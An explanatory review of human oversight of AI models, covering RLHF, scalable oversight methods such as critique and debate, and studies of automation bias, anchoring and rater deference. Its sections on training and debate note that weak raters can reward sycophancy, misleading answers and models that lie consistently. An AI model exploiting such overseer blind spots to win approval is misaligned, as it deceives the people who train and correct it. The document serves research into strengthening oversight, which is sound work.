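# Human-computer interaction findings and the human oversight of superhuman AI models

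## What do human overseers of AI models do, and why might they fail?

Human overseers judge an AI model's output, and their judgements help to train, assess or stop the model. Many overseers are raters, who score, label or compare the model's answers. Others review the work of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own, and decide whether to accept it. In some experiments the overseer is a judge, who follows an argument between two AI systems and decides which side is right. AI developers rely on these people because computers have no formula for scoring much of what developers want from a model, such as truthful answers or tactful advice.

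Human oversight works only if the overseers are right often enough. Research on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and work with computers, gives some reason to doubt that they will be. People who supervise machines tend to defer to them (automation bias) and to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring). AI developers also now ask people to judge models whose knowledge exceeds their own in many fields.

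### How a preference becomes a reward

The best-known method for training a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that earn higher rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. There is no ready-made score for how well a model explains inflation, so RLHF uses human feedback to learn one.

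Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human preferences to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. People needed three to five seconds for a typical pair, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model supplied the feedback for the rest.

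Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test, and went through these steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to one prompt, contractors rank them, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
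3. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that its scores go up.

Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these rankings to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. However, the contractors agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

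The reward model ties scores to preferences with a simple rule. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for two answers, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater chooses answer A is 50%, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the scores only if it changed what the raters chose.

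Developers now have sources of reward other than human raters. Where a computer can check the answer, as with many problems in mathematics and programming, they can reward correct answers directly. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a turn to rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a second AI model checks and combines into a score. A model can also supply preferences in place of people, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents as a response to the cost of human labelling. But people are still involved. Anthropic says in the system card (the safety and capability report) for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

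### Where a mistaken approval enters training

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can take paracetamol every day while on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. According to answer A, they can, because paracetamol is the painkiller doctors recommend for people on warfarin and it has no effect on clotting. According to answer B, an occasional dose is usually fine, but regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect, so the patient may need extra blood tests. B is right, but the person rating the answers has a history degree and only a few minutes to choose. The rater picks A because it is shorter and more confidently worded, and because a quick search turns up plenty of pages that recommend paracetamol over aspirin for warfarin patients, which seem to confirm it.

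One slip like this does little harm. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the person responds at random. Random errors favor each answer about equally, so with enough comparisons the better answer still comes out ahead. But the historian's error isn't random, because other raters with the same gaps in their knowledge will tend to make it too when they look at the same search results.

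If 70% of raters prefer A, the rule above fits best when A's score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The reward model then predicts the raters' preference correctly but gives the higher score to an answer that is wrong about warfarin, and the training process cannot detect the error.

Reinforcement learning can then make things much worse. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model to maximise the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from its starting point. If training finds the exact optimum of that trade-off, it multiplies the odds of A against B by (70/30) to the power 1/β. With β at 0.5, a model that starts out giving the two answers equally often ends up giving A about 84% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of A are nearly 4,800 to one. So a 70% majority for the wrong answer can produce a model that almost never gives the right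 one. Real training stops short of the optimum and chooses among far more than two answers, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

The damage could also spread beyond one drug, because the reward model has to score answers that no person has seen. It may have learned from raters to favour short, confident answers that agree with the first page of search results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that when people can't evaluate a model well, their feedback may reward behaviour that only looks good, including misleading information and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

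Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked 475 people to fact-check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The raters could search the web, and the researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters was right 80.6% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7% on the same 1,918 sentences. The answer key came from other, more careful human raters, so these figures measure agreement with those raters rather than accuracy itself. Even so, an error rate of one in four is high for judgments that developers might use as a training signal.

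### Models that outdo their raters

Similar results appear outside fact-checking. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and compared the labels given by 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and themselves, three doctoral students, using the same texts and instructions. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less often. Agreement does not establish accuracy, and the researchers think many of the disputed texts have no single right label. Still, the results suggest that crowd workers may be a poor substitute for careful readers.

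The gap is much wider at the top end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that those models solved two open problems in black-hole physics before release and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. A typical rater could not tell whether the black-hole results were right, even with a search engine.

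Checking the work of AI models is still useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. This is awkward for overseers, because the models are good enough to be hard to follow but still produce work that a competent professional would send back.

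### Scalable oversight

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by what a person can contribute. For some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a person can show the model what to do. For others, such as the backflip, a person can't perform the task but can recognise success. For a third kind, a person can't tell a good answer from a bad one without help, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too complicated. Ordinary RLHF needs a rater who can recognise success. On the warfarin question, the historian can't do this unaided, but a pharmacist could.

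Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer accurately supervise a more capable model. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ask that such supervision stay reliable after models pass human level, including when a model knows important things that people don't or is deliberately misleading them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who had the more modest aim of making good use of limited human oversight. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest covering a huge number of outputs.

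One method is AI critique, in which an assistant model looks for flaws and the rater decides whether they are real. For the warfarin question, it might point out that answer A ignores the effect of daily doses. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reported that labelers found more flaws with this kind of help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), models working alone caught many more deliberately inserted programming errors than contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on a task. Some contractors lacked the specialist knowledge the code required.

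In debate, two AI systems take turns arguing for different answers, and a judge then picks the winner. Each system is rewarded for winning. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a hypothesis to test. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

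Decomposition breaks a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. The historian might struggle to check the whole warfarin answer but manage to check a narrower point, such as whether a particular medical guideline mentions daily use. Recursive reward modelling, a related idea, uses models that people have supervised on easier judgements to help with harder ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses reward models that score each step of an answer's reasoning, and notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and code, where a single step often has a checkable answer.

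Finally, an AI rater can do most of the rating while people check it. People may write the principles it applies, as in the Constitutional AI method, inspect a sample of its ratings, or rate the cases where its confidence is low. In that last arrangement, the historian would see the warfarin question only if the AI rater had low confidence in its rating.

*Comprehension Audits* reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production. This claim must exclude plain AI feedback, which Anthropic introduced into training with Constitutional AI in 2022. Companies also don't publish everything they do. Still, most of the evidence about these methods comes from experiments.

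All of them still require a person to decide whether to believe a machine. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. The historian who couldn't evaluate answer A now has to evaluate both answer A and a critic's objection to it, which may also be wrong.

### Earlier research on people who supervise machines

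For decades, psychologists and engineers have studied people in roughly this position, including pilots with autopilots, operators in the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants, and doctors whose software marks suspicious spots on a scan. Much of this human-automation research is about when people follow the machine and when they should. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Jain and colleagues borrow the idea of appropriate reliance from a 2004 paper by Lee and See, who took it to mean trust that matches what the system can do. Jain and colleagues also argue that amplified oversight is fundamentally a problem in human-computer interaction, and that AI developers should use the field's findings.

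That field's studies usually take three things for granted, often without spelling them out.

The operator could in principle do the task or check it. A pilot can fly the aircraft by hand, and a radiologist can read the scan with the software switched off. The machine saves effort or catches lapses, but the person knows what a correct result looks like and could produce one with enough time.

The correct answer becomes known when a biopsy comes back or an inspection shows whether a valve was stuck. In a laboratory study, the experimenter knows it from the start. Researchers can therefore count how often people were wrong to agree with the machine, and operators can learn from experience how far to trust it.

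Engineers tune an autopilot to hold its altitude, not to win the pilot's approval. It may well have faults, and the pilot may miss them, but nothing in its design selects for faults that pilots tend to miss.

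## Why do people accept a machine's wrong advice?

Some of the earliest evidence comes from simulated cockpits. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study in which Mosier and colleagues had pilots respond to an engine fire. Some pilots had an electronic checklist that recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them followed it even though other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

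Shutting down the good engine is an error of commission, which means following a machine's wrong prompt when other available evidence contradicts it. People also make errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a pilot using autopilot may not notice the aircraft drifting off its altitude because no alarm sounds. Someone rating chatbot answers to the warfarin question can make an error of commission by believing the false claim that paracetamol has no effect on clotting, or an error of omission by not noticing that an answer leaves out the blood tests.

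### The cockpit experiments

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

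Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, compared with only 3% for students without it. Students followed the wrong instructions 65% of the time, and almost a quarter of those with the aid followed all six.

Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But the aid alone was right on 88, so adding a person raised the score by less than one event. The students caught between five and six of the aid's twelve mistakes and got about five events wrong that the aid had handled correctly.

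Professional pilots did no better in the simulator tests reported in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998). During one flight, the alert display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would also show a real fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Some also remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. The more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

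### Crews, training and accountability

Adding a second person to monitor didn't reduce errors when Skitka's team ran the simulation again with 144 students. Some worked alone and others worked in pairs where both members were responsible for monitoring, and the pairs made as many errors. This might be social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the job, although the experiment couldn't confirm that.

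The same experiment tested three sets of instructions. The researchers told one group of students that they could check the aid's prompts against the gauges and another that they must. They taught a third group about automation bias, describing both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Students told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong prompts. Those taught about the bias followed 2.59, a reliable improvement, but those told they must check followed 3.31, which was not reliably better. For half the students, the display also added the word "Verify" to every prompt, which had no effect. Nothing the researchers tried reduced errors of omission.

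The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but perhaps they were just more careful people. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding students accountable for something else, such as their response times, would presumably not encourage them to look at the gauges.

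### Attention and the effort of checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research and offered an explanation that covers automation bias and a related problem, complacency. Complacency means that people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine does a task than when they do it by hand. Both problems, in this account, start with too much trust in the machine and work through attention. Someone with several things to do looks less often at the part that a reliable machine is handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, which rewards the habit, so they look even less. When the machine does fail, they either don't see the contrary evidence or glance at it without taking it in. (Whether people can stay alert for rare failures at all is the subject of a later section.)

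Three further experiments by Skitka fit this explanation fairly well. Students read about an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and chose which to follow. The scenario included how reliable each source was, so they didn't have to look for the evidence. The preference for the computer disappeared, with an average of 0.01 in an aircraft scenario on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Students generally followed the more reliable source. This suggests that the students in the simulator followed wrong prompts because they hadn't looked at the gauges, rather than because they had looked and trusted the computer more.

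In the scenarios, when one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, students tended to favour acting, whichever source recommended it. The aid in the simulator nearly always recommended pressing something, so a preference for action may explain some of the errors there.

Divided attention doesn't fully explain automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed studies from aviation and health care and found the bias even when people had only one task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on a scan. They argued that the bias depends on the mental work needed to verify the machine's output, which can be heavy even when a person has nothing else to do. Checking a computer's reading of a heart trace, for example, requires reading the trace oneself, which is more work than glancing at a gauge.

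Lyell and colleagues then tested 120 final-year medical students on simulated prescribing in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). In simple cases, wrong alerts raised errors of commission by 65.8% compared with having no alerts, and missing alerts raised errors of omission by 33.3%. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. The researchers expected harder cases and interruptions to affect automation bias by increasing mental load, but they made no difference. The explanation based on mental load is therefore less secure than the one based on checking. Kupfer and colleagues give some further support to the checking explanation in *Check the box!* (2023), which found that the quality of decisions in AI-assisted hiring depended on how thoroughly people verified the system's output.

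Other people look at the evidence and still follow the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, and their best example is an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Participants in a trust game looked at another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Of those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, while 44% did when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. Inattention can't easily explain this, because the participants had already studied the record and reached a view.

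### Anchoring on the machine's answer

A machine's answer can also affect a person's judgement by serving as its starting point. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) showed how strong this effect can be by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to people starting from the number in front of them and adjusting too little.

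The same pattern appeared when the starting point came from the participants' own work. Students had five seconds to estimate either 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 or the same product in descending order. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending version and 2,250 for the descending one. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, and those who began with 8 × 7 started from a bigger number.

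Unlike a spin of the wheel, an AI system's answer usually carries information, so a sensible person should move towards it, but doing so leads to mistakes when the answer is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The study can't separate anchoring from trust, since a radiologist who simply believed the system would have made the same mistakes.

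Someone who forms an opinion first has a different starting point. If the machine then disagrees, they can see the disagreement and have a reason to look again, whereas a person who sees the machine's answer first may never find out what they would have thought without it. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI system's findings agreed with it less often, but this was so whether the system was right or wrong. Going first made them more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. (Interfaces that require a first judgement come up again later, along with other ways of making people think before they accept an answer.)

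People also sometimes give up a correct first opinion when a machine contradicts it. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they dropped their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

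### Algorithm aversion

People can also be too reluctant to use a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants forecast outcomes such as how well business-school applicants would do, and let them choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had first seen how far off the model's forecasts were were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. People seemed to forgive a person's errors more readily than a model's.

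This finding is compatible with the cockpit results because the experiments posed different problems. Dietvorst's participants had evidence of the model's errors and made one deliberate choice about whether to rely on it. Skitka's students had to decide repeatedly, while busy with other tasks, whether to look at a gauge. Their answers afterwards show that the same person can underrate an aid and still follow its wrong advice. On average, they guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they had followed most of its wrong instructions.

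People's expectations also affect how much they trust a machine. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) found that most people expected an automated aid to do much better than a human assistant before they had seen either at work. Trust tends to fall after visible mistakes, but explaining why the aid might err raised it again, even among participants who knew that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had. So aversion is most likely when errors are easy to see and the person has an alternative, while automation bias is most likely when the machine has a good reputation and its errors are hard to see. Rating chatbot answers looks more like the second situation, since the historian who picks the wrong answer about warfarin will probably never find out that it was wrong.

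### When it makes sense to defer

Accepting a machine's wrong advice may sometimes be reasonable. If a machine is right more often than you are and you can't tell which of its answers are wrong, following it every time gives you the best results you can get. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something they can't verify in a reasonable time, or at all.

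Even when you can check, it may not be worth the trouble. Let p be the probability that the machine is right, d the probability that a check exposes an error if there is one, L the cost of accepting an error and c the cost of a check. Checking pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Skitka's aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time, and gauges exposed every error. Under those conditions, checking is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 17 times as much as a check. If a historian uses a chatbot that is also right 94% of the time, but her checks catch only one error in five, an error has to cost about 83 times as much as a check. As machines get better and their output gets harder to verify, a person paid by the task has less reason to check.

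This argument explains a lot, including why people relax around reliable machines. It doesn't explain the pilots' behavior, because looking at five other indicators takes seconds and shutting down a working engine is a serious matter. It also fits poorly with the results from Skitka's students. If they were saving attention for something more valuable, they should have done better at the joystick task, but they didn't. They also overestimated how often the aid was wrong, which gave them more reason to check it.

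The pathologists are a harder case, because nobody recorded how confident they were. An expert who is unsure and knows that the system has a good record could reasonably defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that over-reliance depends on how good the system actually is, not on how unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI scoring system was trained on too few such applicants, but accepts its high-risk score because it has generally been accurate. That does look like a mistake, because the officer had a specific reason to doubt that score. Without such a reason, a person can reasonably follow the machine's advice even when it turns out to be wrong.

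Even reasonable deference creates an additional problem when the person deferring is an overseer. A pilot who follows a good autopilot gets a safe flight, but a rater who always follows the model gives the developer the model's own answers labelled as human judgements, so the developer learns nothing about where the model is wrong.

### The EU AI Act and awareness

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in education, credit scoring and criminal justice. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output, which the Act calls automation bias. The duty concerns systems in use, so it would not normally apply to someone rating a chatbot's answers for training. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias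 in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first that any EU law has mentioned explicitly.

Laux and Ruschemeier see several problems with the duty. It falls on the company that provides the system, but the organisation that uses it controls the overseers' workload, training and working conditions, all of which can affect automation bias. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because one bad decision doesn't prove bias, and in areas such as fair hiring, people may disagree about what the right decision was. They worry that providers will simply add a notice, and argue that the duty should require measures that reduce the bias. A notice might even do harm if organisations then rely on overseers who can't do the job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight makes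 people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

Teaching people about automation bias seems to help a little. All of Skitka's students knew that the aid was fallible, but those who had a lesson on automation bias followed fewer of its wrong prompts. They still followed 43% of them, and the lesson did not reduce errors of omission, perhaps because without a prompt nothing reminds people to check. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, and Lyell and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the interventions tested so far had had little success.

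## Do people who rate language models defer to them?

Unlike a pilot reading an alert display, someone rating a language model can ask for its reasons, rephrase the question, or clear the conversation and see whether the answer changes. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested whether this kind of conversation helps people get reliable answers from an unreliable model.

They used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers pick a task where the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants work with the model without help from the experts, whose answers are used only to score the result. This is a small version of the problem of supervising a more capable model, with the advantage that researchers can check the results.

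Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two collections. MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, some at professional level. QuALITY contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, too little time to read a story in full. The assistant was a chatbot with 52 billion parameters.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
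| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people scored about ten points higher than the model's best result on both tasks. They credited the way they questioned the model. Some asked for individual facts before mentioning the exam question, or turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

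The results counted only four people per task, because the researchers dropped one from each group who had done far better than the others without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which made their task easier than overseeing a model that knows more than anyone, where nobody can provide such feedback. They were also overconfident. On MMLU, when the group's combined confidence was at the maximum of 99%, its combined answers were right 81% of the time.

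### Answering what you know

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and offered a less favorable explanation for the MMLU result. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

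Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations as well as more mistakes, so the transcripts don't prove that questioning the model was useless. But the simple strategy could produce roughly the score that Bowman's participants got. Suppose people know a share k of the answers and guess among four options on the others. Their unassisted score then gives

k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = 0.572

which makes k about 0.43. Now suppose they keep those answers and copy the model's on the remaining 57% of questions. When asked directly, without special prompting, the model was also right 57.2% of the time. If it does equally well on the questions people don't know, the total comes to about 75.6%, and the real participants scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard. Still, nobody needs to have caught the model in a mistake to explain most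 of the gain.

This matters because the strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its overseer knows. The overseer's own answers then add nothing, and on every other question the overseer just repeats the model.

The explanation doesn't work for QuALITY, where participants had no prior knowledge of the stories to rely on. Conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy on that task. Participants could check the model's claims against the text, which may be why they did well.

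### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The longer version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives the details. Each of 192 participants got four two-choice questions, gave a first guess, and then talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. The researchers gave them the questioning strategies that had seemed to help Bowman's participants. They also arranged the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

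Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model, they reached 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers.

The participants were somewhat critical of the model's answers. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong, so wrong answers gained less credibility but still became more believable. When the model's direct answer was wrong, participants ended up with the right one in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%), compared with the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin. The overall score implies that they also failed to settle on the right answer in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the model had it.

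The 72 successes also make the questioning look more effective than it was. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. A few more were accidents, such as participants entering the opposite of what they meant. In 40 cases, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its responses, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or lied competently.

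Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, much like a single-round debate. Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but these participants moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when that answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The probabilities these participants gave were also less accurate overall, presumably because they doubted a model that was right three times out of four.

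Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, and this also had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they followed the model. However, the bonus, which nobody earned, rewarded correct answers only indirectly, because it depended on whether an AI model would become much more accurate by imitating the participant's questioning.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

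Recchia and colleagues' main experiment was a less harsh test than seven minutes per question with no way to look anything up. They hired 106 British freelancers, gave them 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks, and paid $17.50 per question. Participants gave an initial probability, read an answer by GPT-4 that argued for one option, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants again knew that it made mistakes.

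Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the extra help were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which is no significant difference. The questions weren't very good. Experts looked at those for the twelve problems that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer. (Jain and colleagues tried other kinds of help with fact-checking, which the next section covers.)

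More worryingly, when GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after reading it, and even more confident after 20 minutes of trying to check it. This happened in both groups, and also among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Their explanations suggest why. Many had looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing, and counted that in its favour. One participant who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

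Finding no mistake in an answer is only weak evidence that it is right if your search would probably have missed one. Suppose you start 75% confident and your research exposes a wrong answer one time in five. If you find nothing, your confidence should rise only to about 79%, and if you find the mistake, it should fall sharply. Most people researching a wrong answer would therefore become slightly more confident, but the few who found the mistake would pull the average well down, whereas in the experiment the average went up.

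Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what you already believe. They may well be right, but there were only twelve wrong answers, and the web might be misleading on exactly the questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. To rule that out, you would want to know what people conclude from the same research when they haven't seen GPT-4's answer first.

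The closest thing to that comparison is a group of ten people who did the task with web searches alone. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them got 90% and 88%, beating all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst got 50%. Most people who had seen the answers scored within a few points of 74%, just under GPT-4's own score. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results roughly fit the idea that seeing the model's answers moved both good and bad researchers' scores closer to the model's.

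### Labels that start with a suggestion

Many human labels now begin as a model's suggestion, which a person, often called an annotator, then reviews. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much this changes the labels. They hired 410 people to mark the themes in quotations from community conversations, mainly ones in New York about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

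Annotators who worked without suggestions agreed with 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have given. When others saw GPT-4's labels first, agreement rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Highlighting the suggested labels in advance increased unanimity the most, with all five people endorsing 38% of GPT-4's labels, up from 8% without suggestions. The suggestions made annotators feel more confident but didn't save time, although annotators who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were.

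The number of quotations labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The original number wasn't necessarily right, because people can reasonably disagree about what a quotation is about, and GPT-4 may have drawn annotators' attention to themes they had missed. But a developer who used the reviewed labels to grade GPT-4 would get a badly inflated result. Its average F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and surplus labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 without any change to the model, because the reviewers had made the labels more like GPT-4's.

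Other annotators deferred less. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that people labelling video accepted only 24.2% of the model's suggested segments without changes, but notes that someone can edit a suggestion heavily and still be influenced by its structure. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's mistakes, especially where it had labelled an irrelevant tweet as a comment.

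How often people catch a model's mistakes seems to depend heavily on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI system, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the errors themselves. People caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

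At least some of what looks like deference in these experiments may be lack of knowledge, which would produce mistakes in both directions. In one of the other tables, the AI's figure was right, but seeing why required knowing about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of people accepted the figure, and most wrongly overruled the AI.

Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, the sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which is surprising because earlier research found that seeing algorithms make mistakes strongly put people off them. Participants rejected fewer figures when they were asked to type in the correct value for each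 one they rejected, presumably because agreeing was less work.

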